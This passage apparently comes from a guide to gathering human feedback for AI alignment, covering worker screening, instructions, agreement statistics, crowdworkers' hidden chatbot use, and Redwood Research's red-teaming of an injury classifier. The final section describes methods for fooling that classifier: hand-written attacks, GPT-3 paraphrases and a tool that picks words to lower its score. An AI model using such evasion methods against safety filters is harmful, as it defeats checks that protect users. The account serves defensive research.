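The researchers' own disagreements show why this stage is useful. When they chose between two summaries, they agreed with each other 65 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the difficulty. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Some of the increase may come from one person persuading another, but much of the earlier disagreement probably came from oversights and unstated standards.

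A pilot also helps a team choose what form the answers should take. The 2019 team first asked workers to rate summaries from 1 to 10. Good workers often used the scale differently from each other, many scores bunched around 7 and 8, and workers changed their standards as the model's output changed. The team switched to having workers pick the best of four summaries, which also saved time because they could read the article once for all four. In 2020, workers compared only two summaries and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale.

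The 2020 team also had workers read each summary and write down what they thought it meant before they saw the post. Workers who read the post first would often miss ambiguities, and would then favor summaries that are unclear to anyone who hasn't read it. For example, in "My sister told Anna about the affair and now she won't speak to me," only someone who has read the post can tell which woman is angry.

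Collecting demonstrations also requires someone to supply the prompts. Early in the InstructGPT project, few customers were sending GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI's workers wrote prompts themselves. These included ordinary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and requests based on the uses companies had described when they applied for access. Almost nine tenths of the 12,725 training demonstrations were responses to the workers' prompts. That count overstates the variety of the prompts, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by using different sets of its examples.

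### Choosing the workers

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's workers to notice sensitive content and respond to it well. Its screening test had four parts:

1. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers had already labeled the same items and looked for about 75 percent agreement.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to real customers' prompts by overall quality. The researchers again looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own choices.
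3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.
4. Candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it used these answers to assemble a team that covered many areas.

The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choices by judgment, without seeing the candidates' names.

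A model trained on the choices of this carefully picked group might not please anyone else. To test this, the team hired more workers through the same vendors, without screening them, and used none of their work for training. The new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. The model had evidently learned more than its trainers' quirks, but this test, like the one on reward models described earlier, covers only people hired through the same channels.

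The unscreened workers also agreed with one another more often, 77.3 percent of the time compared with 72.6 percent for the screened group. If the two groups judged similar items, the test didn't make workers more consistent overall. It may still have helped with sensitive content, but that appeared in only about 7 percent of the comparison prompts, so an improvement there would hardly change the overall agreement rate.

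Anthropic had workers talk with its model about anything they liked and pick the better of two possible replies at each turn. The team began with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced some 80 percent of the data, so the researchers read those people's conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They added people from Upwork after similar light vetting, which brought the core group to around 30.

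Bai and colleagues assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They didn't test this systematically, but they had a reason not to select workers by how often others agreed with their choices. When workers reviewed one another's choices, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because better conversations led to harder decisions. If Anthropic had dismissed the people with the lowest scores, it might have lost some of its best workers.

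### Training workers and staying in contact

In OpenAI's 2020 project, workers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the workers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

After that, workers discussed hard comparisons in a shared chat room, could come to office hours and sometimes talked through disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers also showed workers cases where their judgments differed from those of other workers. OpenAI paid these workers by the hour.

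About half of Anthropic's core workers came from Mechanical Turk, which pays per task, and the rest came from Upwork, where Anthropic paid by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85 percent of the core workers' comparisons. They took on more work, and their pay rewarded quicker conversations. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork.

Workers can spot problems that researchers miss. Anthropic sent its core group tasks and advice every day over Slack, and workers reported bugs there. When workers pointed out that a new version of the model replied more slowly, Anthropic raised the pay per task.

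In 2019, the workers rating text for OpenAI had no way to stop a training run that was going badly. During one run, a change made while refactoring the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce whatever workers rated lowest. Their instructions called for very low marks for sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the mistake only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every worker a way to stop training, like the cord that lets Toyota factory workers stop the production line. A small team can come close to that with a chat channel and someone who is always on call.

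The 2019 schedule also made supervision harder. Workers judged a model that was still changing in response to their answers, so careless answers could affect training before anyone caught them. In 2020 the team collected a large batch of judgments, retrained the model and then collected another batch. This was slower, but the researchers could check each batch and talk to the workers before training on it.

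### Did the closer supervision work?

Workers' judgments came much closer to the researchers' between 2019 and 2020. In 2019, a worker and a researcher comparing Reddit summaries chose the same one of four only 38 percent of the time, while two researchers did so 61 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 25 percent. In 2020, on a set of two-way comparisons, workers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Chance agreement there would be 50 percent, so the percentages from the two years aren't directly comparable, but the gap between workers and researchers had closed. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that workers agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time.

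Feedback slightly reduced copying in the larger of the two main models from 2020. About 46 percent of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the original post, compared with 49 percent for a model of the same size that had only imitated human-written summaries. In the smaller model, feedback raised the figure from 49 to 53 percent.

Besides improving the instructions, the researchers started training in 2020 from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. A 2019 model that started the same way copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit, even with the old instructions. The 2020 models were also larger, so we can't tell from the two projects how much of the improvement came from the workers.

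Some of the workers' apparent mistakes in 2019 may not have been mistakes. They had preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary, which the researchers took as a sign that workers were judging the wrong thing. Workers did the same in 2020, and this time the researchers read 143 of the comparisons. Workers had strongly preferred the opening sentences in 20 of them. Of those 20 human-written summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the workers' choices were mostly reasonable.

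A team that finds its workers disagreeing with it should therefore read the disputed items before it retrains anyone.

The new procedure didn't remove every bias. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other workers preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66 percent of the time. The model was about as good as the workers at recognizing improvements that made a summary longer. A reward model can therefore be more biased toward length than the people whose judgments it was trained on.

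Collecting the data carefully also took thousands of hours of workers' time and a lot of the researchers' own. OpenAI couldn't afford to collect an equally large set of demonstrations, so it never learned whether spending the same money on them would have helped more.

### Detailed rules or the workers' own judgment

Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It wanted to know whether its training methods worked, which didn't require a precise definition of either word. It also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one that researchers had checked more closely.

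| Project | Workers | Written guidance | How the team chose workers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Scale AI | A few lines, plus about 100 examples | Scale tested them on items its trusted workers had labeled | 38 to 44 percent with researchers, choosing one of four |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Ranked criteria, examples and answers to common questions | Speed and agreement during paid training | About 73 percent with researchers, choosing one of two |
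| InstructGPT, 2022 | Upwork and Scale AI | Definitions, examples and rules for trade-offs | A four-part screening test | 72.6 percent with one another |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Short instructions, with more advice later | Quality of their writing | About 63 percent with researchers, choosing one of two |

Anthropic's 63 percent agreement figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were harder than usual. The figure is still low, since random choices would agree 50 percent of the time. Yet the best reward model trained on the workers' choices scored 86 percent on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which people averaged 75 percent. Workers also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against reading too much into that result.

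Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons, which makes this less surprising. If each worker is right 63 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 100 workers judging the same question will be right more than 99 percent of the time. A reward model benefits in a similar way from training on many similar comparisons.

Mistakes that workers share don't cancel out. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them that the model made up websites, but they still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. In its three most confident mistakes on the separate test, the reward model similarly scored a thorough but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers wrote those answers, and the reward model was trained only on machine-written ones, so the unfamiliar style may also have contributed to the mistakes.

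Longer or clearer instructions do not fix a badly chosen question. In Anthropic's conversations about harmful requests, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. This was a natural way to search for failures, but the conversations kept getting more harmful, and workers seldom got to reward a good way of handling such a request. Bai and colleagues thought this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other teams to have workers choose the better reply.

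Light instructions save researchers' time and bring in ideas the team wouldn't have thought of. Surge AI later advertised a similar time saving in its case study on Anthropic, saying that researchers can start new jobs without spending months on long guidelines. But when workers use their own definitions, the team can't say exactly what its data measures, and another team would struggle to repeat the study.

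Detailed rules make the target clear and let a team trace a bad result to a particular line. They also take weeks of work and pass on the researchers' blind spots, as the hedging about the pumpkin shows.

For most alignment experiments, the rules are worth the trouble. A team that wants to reduce flattery, for instance, has to define flattery before it can claim to have reduced it. But if the team wants to find out what people like, it should let them judge without rules. For cases in between, it seems sensible to start with short instructions, read a few hundred results and write rules only for the mistakes that many workers share.

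### Whose preferences enter the data

The InstructGPT and Anthropic workers who answered surveys do not resemble the people who now use chatbots. Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 workers answered an anonymous survey. Of those who did, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 percent had a university degree. Of the 28 core workers Anthropic surveyed, 19 were white and none was over 54.

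OpenAI's customers influenced the data, as did the workers and the researchers who instructed them. Customers supplied about 80 percent of the prompts for comparisons, so they largely determined which subjects the model was trained on. Many of them had been admitted from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees. The customers' users had no direct say, though their preferences might differ from those of the companies serving them.

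The way a team combines judgments can hide disagreement. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one worker rank each set of answers. Suppose 60 percent of workers prefer blunt criticism of an essay and 40 percent prefer gentle criticism. Over many comparisons, the reward model learns that blunt answers win 60 percent of the time, and by the formula given earlier it scores them about 0.4 higher. With enough training toward the higher score, the chatbot gives nearly every user blunt criticism, including the two in five who would have chosen gentle criticism.

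Only about 1 percent of InstructGPT's comparison prompts asked for a moral judgment, and about 8 percent asked for opinions. But workers' tastes in length, tone and caution affect answers on every subject, so they may matter more than the workers' politics.

Hiring more people through the same vendors would estimate that group's taste more precisely without making the group more representative. Ouyang and colleagues proposed giving a minority's preferences extra weight when an answer mainly affects that minority, or training models that can adopt different groups' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues thought researchers' own labels were a poor standard for tasks where people disagree about what is right. They wanted the affected groups to help define good behavior and do some of the labeling.

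Detailed instructions shift influence from the workers to the researchers, who are even fewer and have more in common. That may be fine in an experiment on summarizing, but it is harder to defend in a chatbot that advises millions of people about their marriages. A team can at least publish its instructions, survey its workers and have several people judge the items where it expects values to differ. It should also keep each person's answer.

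### From short answers to rubrics

The examples that workers write have become much longer. Half of the InstructGPT demonstrations for worker-written prompts were at most 18 tokens, or about a dozen words (a token is a word or a piece of one), and half of those for customers' prompts were at most 39 tokens. Katya's tasks at Mercor, each with an ideal answer and a list of criteria, took hours. Developers can now get many ordinary preference judgments from AI models, so they have more reason to pay people for work like this.

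Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for the question "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" One criterion might be that the answer gives the legal deadline for returning the money or asks where the tenant lives. Others might be that it explains the difference between damage and normal wear, and that it cites only real laws. A second person or an AI judge then checks the answer against each criterion separately.

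In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues argued that two people may disagree about which of a summary's faults is the worst, but each can often agree that the other has found a real fault. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers wrote rubrics for workers to apply to every summary. Experts now often write a separate rubric for each question, so a team has to teach them to write criteria as well as judge answers. A good way to test a rubric is to give it to somebody who hasn't seen the ideal answer and check whether they can apply every line.

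The copying problem can return in a new form if a model trains on the lawyer's rubric. The model could score well with a rambling answer that mentions every point, even if the tenant learns nothing from it. The team can check for this before using a rubric by writing such an answer and scoring it.

Rubrics also give fewer people more influence. A worker who makes an odd choice between two replies affects one comparison out of thousands, but if the lawyer forgets to include small claims court in a rubric, every answer to that question can earn full marks without mentioning it. A second lawyer should therefore write rubrics for some of the same questions before seeing the first lawyer's, so the team can find out how much of the standard reflects professional consensus rather than one person's taste.

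## Checking the quality of the data

In a finished dataset, a label that a worker spent ten minutes on looks the same as one that took two seconds. Most ways of telling them apart need extra data, such as hidden test items or a record of how long each task took, so a team has to plan its checks before the work starts. It also has to expect workers to adapt to those checks. Edwin Chen of Surge told the Center for Data Innovation (2022) that quality control is often an adversarial problem, like filtering spam.

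| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items with known answers | Workers who guess or have misread the instructions | Poor judgment on items too hard to have a known answer |
| Repeated labeling, in which several workers label the same item | Careless slips; ambiguous items | Mistakes that most workers make |
| Review by researchers | Misunderstandings that nobody thought to test for | Rare errors; the researchers' own blind spots |
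| Agreement statistics | Workers who apply different standards | A standard that is wrong but shared |
| Time logs | Answers that came too fast for anyone to have read the task | Slow but careless work; most use of chatbots |
| Detection of AI-written work | Pasted text and typical chatbot prose | Edited prose; ratings and choices, which leave no prose to examine |

### Test items, spot checks and time logs

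A team that mixes items with known answers into the ordinary work can score every worker without reading everything they do. The score is unreliable if there are only a few such items. If the team uses 10 test items and drops anyone who gets fewer than 8 right, it loses about 7 percent of the workers whose true accuracy is 90 percent and keeps about 17 percent of those whose true accuracy is 60 percent. With 30 test items and a cutoff of 24, both figures fall below 3 percent.

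Test items tend to be clear-cut, because somebody had to be sure of the answer. A worker can pass all of them and still be poor at the borderline cases the study is about. Workers who learn to recognize test items can try hard only on those, so the team should make test items look like the others and keep replacing them. If several good workers miss the same test item, the answer key is probably wrong.

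Researchers can find nothing wrong in a random sample of the work even when the data has serious errors. If 3 percent of the labels are seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 items will include none of them about one time in twenty. Researchers should also read a few items from every worker, since a random sample comes mostly from the workers who did the most. They should label each item themselves before looking at the worker's answer, because it's easy to go along with an answer they have already seen.

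Time logs expose people who answer faster than anyone could read, but they are not much use for catching people who use chatbots. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. The participants who seemed to be using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others. The gap could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the fastest workers were the ones using AI.

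An old-fashioned comprehension question did better. Chatbots at the time could answer it easily, yet only 67 percent of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91 percent of everyone else. Xu and Malkin guess that the suspected users had a chatbot do the writing but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them.

### Agreement beyond chance

For example, two raters might read 200 chatbot answers and mark whether each one flatters the user. Rater A says yes to 60, rater B says yes to 50, and both say yes to 40.

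| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A says no | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 answers, or 0.85. But they would often agree even if they paid no attention to the answers, because both usually say no. If A said yes at random to 30 percent and B to 25 percent, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the answers and both would say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance toward perfect agreement:

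kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is large when the behavior is rare, as it often is in safety work. If two raters each flag 10 of 200 answers and have 5 in common, they agree 95 percent of the time. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.47. Kappa is the better description here, since the raters agree on just 5 of the 15 answers that either flagged. Because kappa depends so much on how common the behavior is, no single cutoff for a "good" value makes sense across studies, and a team should publish the whole table of counts.

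Kappa works for two raters and plain categories. For more raters, missing labels or rating scales, researchers often use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. When two researchers rated how likely each drone-survey response was to be AI-written, their alpha was 0.72. Xu and Malkin had expected ratings of how detailed a response was to be more objective, but alpha for those was only 0.47, so even a question that seems concrete may need its terms defined.

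Agreement statistics cannot reveal a mistake that the raters share. For example, two raters who both consider any polite answer flattery will get a high kappa.

### Majority votes and the number of people behind them

The usual remedy for careless mistakes is to have several workers label each item and take the majority's answer. If three workers are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time (all three are right 51.2 percent of the time, and exactly two are right 38.4 percent).

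If all three workers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, and paying for the second and third workers doesn't improve accuracy. In a milder case, an unclear instruction misleads everyone on a tenth of the items, but the workers' other mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right about 87 percent of the time, and adding more workers can't raise that above 90 percent.

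Majority voting lowers accuracy when most workers are wrong, as they can be about the subtle false answers that alignment teams often study. If each worker has only a 40 percent chance of catching such an answer, a majority of three catches it about 35 percent of the time.

A few workers can supply most of a dataset even when the workforce is large. The effective number of workers measures this concentration. It equals 1/Σp², where p is each worker's share of the data and Σ means adding up over all the workers. Suppose 5 of a project's 40 workers supply 70 percent of the data in equal parts, and the other 35 split the remaining 30 percent evenly. Each of the five has a share of 0.14, so together they add 5 × 0.14² = 0.098 to the sum, while the other 35 add less than 0.003. The effective number is therefore about 10, which means the work is as concentrated as if 10 people had done equal amounts.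 Five of the 56 people who produced OpenAI's WebGPT data supplied half of it, so the effective number of workers was at most 18.

The concentration matters more the more the workers differ, and does no harm if all 40 would have given the same labels. The team can check how much they differ by giving some of the busiest workers' items to the others. When it calculates a margin of error, it should count workers as well as labels, because 10,000 labels from 10 people carry less information about people in general than 10,000 labels from 1,000. Limiting each worker to 5 percent of the data guarantees an effective number of workers of at least 20.

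The formula also assumes that each account belongs to a different person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in worker accounts for Prolific, Scale AI's Outlier platform and similar sites. In the drone survey, about 41 percent of participants from Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, compared with none from Prolific. In 2023 the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed a Kenyan annotator who ran several accounts in several countries. The annotator got high marks for quality thanks to ChatGPT, according to a passage reprinted in *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

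### How many workers use AI?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, researchers at the Swiss technical university EPFL, made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023). They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 usable summaries from 44 people.

The researchers trained a detector to spot the AI-written summaries, using human-written texts, mostly summaries from an earlier study, and 320 summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It was right about 99 percent of the time on examples it hadn't seen. GPTZero, a ready-made detector, had caught only 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries. The researchers counted 21 of 46 summaries (46 percent) as AI-written when they included every one that was more likely than not to be, and 15 (33 percent) when they required 98 percent certainty.

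The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the detector didn't use. Five people typed their whole summary, and the detector classed all five summaries as human-written. Among the pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it classed 10 of 13 as AI-written. These results support the estimate of 33 to 46 percent, but the sample was tiny. That range reflects only the choice of threshold, and with sampling error included, the true figure could have been from about 20 to 61 percent. The researchers also picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and the instructions didn't forbid AI.

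A month later, a larger team that included a Prolific employee repeated the task on Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that about a third of 168 workers had used AI, so the problem wasn't confined to Mechanical Turk.

The best recent evidence on Prolific gives a far lower figure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions, with no clear rise over time. About 68 percent of these workers had used it on a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

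Everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure, but the data left out other chatbots, which lowers it. People who cheat a lot may also be less willing to share their records. But the estimate covers more than 127,000 studies, while the earlier ones covered a single task where cheating was tempting, summarizing a medical abstract. Most Prolific studies don't ask for that, so the earlier estimates and this one can both be right.

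In the drone survey, copying and pasting patterns and participants' own admissions suggested that 8 percent of those on Prolific had used AI, which falls between these estimates, and 84 percent of those on Mechanical Turk, which is far higher than any of them. Each group had only about 50 people, and there was no way to confirm who had really used AI. Results like these made Mechanical Turk's closure a smaller loss to research than it would once have been.

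AI agents that complete a whole survey without a person are a separate problem, and the evidence on how common they are conflicts. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the project, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't given them the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may be inattentive humans, who are probably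 more common online than in a supervised room.

There are reports of AI use in expert networks but no measured rate. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. At least one admitted using AI and had lost the job. Another said that people used it "all the time" and that managers dismissed them for it. Mercor, which had hired some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit AI and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used it. That summer, workers told New Scientist much the same about the industry in general. One said, in a passage reposted by Infrapink, that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught.

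A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about a different kind of bad data, which comes from choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Items with known answers should catch this quickly, because someone who always picks the worst answer scores below chance.

### What works against it

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues split 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the summarizing task. With no restrictions, about 28 percent used AI. Directly asking workers not to use it, and showing the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy the text, reduced this to about 16 percent. Asking for a summary "in your own words" did almost nothing. Asking people afterward whether they used AI is less reliable. Of 31 workers whose summaries contained clear signs of AI, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's website,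 only 11 admitted using it.

Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. A team that blocks pasting also loses its best evidence that an answer came from elsewhere. It is usually better to allow pasting, record it, and look for people who copy a question and then paste in a long answer.

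Human readers can help for now, but they shouldn't decide alone. The two researchers on the drone survey passed 11 participants who were flagged in the logs and suspected 6 who weren't. Under the rules in an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI detectors, must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and may not tell workers what raised suspicion. The last rule makes evasion harder, but it leaves an honest worker with no way to contest a mistake.

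Prolific introduced a check for AI-written text in May 2025 and one for AI agents in February 2026. Its chief executive, Bradley, promises buyers twice the cost of any response found to involve an agent. But the text check works only on open-ended questions, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, choices or exact answers. Buyers weren't catching AI-assisted submissions either, and approved 99.6 percent of them, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

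Other platforms monitor workers' screens. Outlier used software that took screenshots at random moments, and reviewers checked them for signs that workers were using a chatbot. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe over Outlier's tracking and identity checks, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). Scale AI says it discloses these practices and that workers agree to them, and regulators have not ruled on the complaints. Screenshots also add to the sensitive data that could be stolen, and they miss chatbot use on a separate phone.

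Since a few people do most of the cheating, it makes sense to check workers over time as well as individual answers. Leaving out the 21 heaviest users of assistance would have reduced assisted submissions from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and inviting only those who did well to the main one.

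For multiple-choice work, a team can plant items that popular chatbots get wrong and most people get right. A worker who gives the chatbots' wrong answers on most of these items is probably copying from a chatbot. The team needs to update the items whenever new models come out.

### Why alignment studies need independent judgment

Many alignment studies need a person's own judgment, so a chatbot's answer is useless to them even if it is correct. By contrast, a company sorting photos into product categories may not care whether a worker asked a chatbot, as long as the category is right.

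Workers who secretly use AI can make an experiment understate the benefit of AI assistance. Suppose people working alone catch 50 percent of a model's errors, and people with an AI assistant catch 70 percent. If three in ten of the people assigned to work alone secretly use a similar assistant, their group catches 56 percent, and the measured benefit shrinks from 20 points to 14. In other designs, secret AI use makes the AI look better than it is. If independent workers would agree with an AI judge 75 percent of the time, but a fifth of them copy the judge's answers, the measured agreement rises to 80 percent.

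When workers use chatbots, results on most of the ordinary quality checks improve. Three workers who consult the same chatbot tend to agree with one another, so kappa rises and majority votes look decisive, although there is only one independent opinion. In the summarizing task, texts that the detector classed as AI-written were much more alike than the others and kept more of the abstract's key terms. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that researchers can no longer take careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

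Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more likely in longer and better-paid tasks, and alignment work tends to be both. A team that studies people's unaided judgment should therefore measure AI use in its own pilot rather than rely on a platform-wide average. AI use in 1 percent of submissions would not matter much, but a higher rate could. For the few most important sessions, the team can watch participants work on a video call or in person.

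Many researchers don't seem to have decided what to do when they find AI-written responses in their data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed such responses, 6 kept them without special treatment.

### Error or disagreement?

*GoEmotions* (Alon and Ko, 2021) presented a Google dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments that human raters had labeled with 27 emotions. The following year, Surge AI asked its own workers whether the original labels on 1,000 randomly chosen comments were reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308, which is the source of the 30 percent figure mentioned earlier in connection with Surge's rise.

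Some of Surge AI's examples of labeling errors are hard to dispute. Google's raters had marked "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger and a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's food as love. Surge blamed the errors on Google's use of raters in India and its decision to show them each comment without the name of the forum or the post it answered. Even a careful rater could not have understood one comment about somebody's "traps" without knowing that it came from a bodybuilding forum, where the word means shoulder muscles.

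The audit has weaknesses besides Surge's commercial interest. Surge's workers judged a label they could already see, and the article doesn't report how often they agreed with one another. Surge also chose which examples to print. An independent practitioner's article, *Agree not to Disagree*, uses GoEmotions as a warning against trusting datasets blindly. This supports the claim that bad labels are common, but not the exact figure of 30 percent. It seems safe to believe that the dataset has a serious problem, but unwise to treat the figure as a measurement.

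Many comments have no single correct emotion, which is part of the difficulty. Kucharski gives an example in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters chose five different combinations of emotions, which included excitement, relief, gratitude and admiration. Approval was the only emotion that two of them picked. Each reading is plausible, and a sixth rater wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

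An error is a label that the worker would withdraw after a second look at the text, the context or the instructions. To separate errors from disagreement, a team can show two workers who labeled an item differently the full context and each other's reasons. If one says, "Oh, I missed that it was sarcastic," the label was an error, but if each understands the other's view and keeps their own, they disagree. A cheaper method is to send workers some of their own items again after a week or two. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, most of the variation is noise.

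When people disagree about a fact, such as whether a cited court case exists, the team should find out who is right and correct the other answers. It should keep the disagreement as data when people differ in taste or values, for example about whether a joke is offensive or whether a chatbot should have refused a request. The spread of answers is itself a finding, and a model can learn from it to predict that 60 percent of people would object, whereas a majority vote would record only a yes. The team should also keep disagreement when the study is about human judges, because a persuasive model may be able to do the most harm on the items that divide them.

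Disagreement among labelers in a pilot often means that a definition is unfinished. For example, it may leave unclear whether "Great question!" counts as flattery. After the researchers rewrite the definition, they should have the affected items relabeled but keep the old labels in case they later change their minds.

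## Paying people to make a model fail

In red teaming, the buyer pays workers to look for inputs that make the model fail, whereas workers who write demonstrations or compare answers are trying to help it. Red teamers tend to settle on the easiest kind of failure the instructions allow, so if the goal is badly worded, the dataset can fill up with failures nobody was worried about.

The nonprofit Redwood Research learned this in 2022. Its project is the best-documented case of an alignment team buying adversarial work from providers, partly because the team published a frank account of what went wrong.

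### A filter for violent fan fiction

Daniel Ziegler, who had led OpenAI's 2019 summarization project, ran the research. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes a system of two models. A generator takes three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence describes someone being injured. If the probability is too high, the system discards the sentence and the generator tries again, up to a total of 100 tries.

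The team used injuries as a stand-in for the rare catastrophic failures that good average behavior can hide. They wanted to know whether adversarial training, in which people search for a model's mistakes and engineers train the model on them, could produce a filter that practically never let an injury through. Surge AI described the target as 99.999 percent reliability.

Redwood chose injuries because ordinary people can recognize them and no simple program could. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler argued that researchers who have an automatic check are tempted to run it a huge number of times. Developers won't be able to do that if the only way to tell whether an AI's action is dangerous is careful human judgment.

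The workers needed a precise definition of what counted as injury. A sentence counted if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury mentioned earlier was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. Surge AI says its staff fervently debated whether to include injuries to zombies, which the definition excluded.

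More than 100 people labeled story snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95 percent of the labels. Most came from Upwork and Surge, and a few answered a Facebook post. Surge's workers used Surge's interface, and the others used a website Redwood built. Redwood tested labelers on ten snippets that its staff had already labeled, and later audited some of their work.

Surge also put together a team of attackers and found that the best ones had a background in creative writing, understood something about AI and were patient enough to keep trying.

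### Three rounds of attacks

| Training data | How people and models produced it | Snippets | Labeled as injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets | The generator continued fan fiction, and workers labeled the results | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attacks | Workers wrote story text to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | GPT-3 reworded the manual attacks, and workers labeled the results | 12,514 | 21% |
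| Tool-assisted rewrites | Workers edited violent snippets with help from software | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, workers typed a story into a web page and saw the classifier's score. They could submit the story if the score was below 5 percent and they believed it contained an injury. Labelers confirmed an injury in fewer than half of these stories (last column), which suggests that many were doubtful from the start.

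Writing attacks from scratch was slow, so in the second round the team had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful ones and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier let through. Workers then checked whether each paraphrase still described an injury. Most did not, but checking took much less time than writing a new attack.

The third round used the rewriting tool, which Ziegler considered one of the project's most exciting contributions. A worker started with a violent snippet that the classifier had flagged. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score, and when the worker clicked on one, it offered plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The worker had to pick replacements that got the snippet past the classifier but kept the injury.

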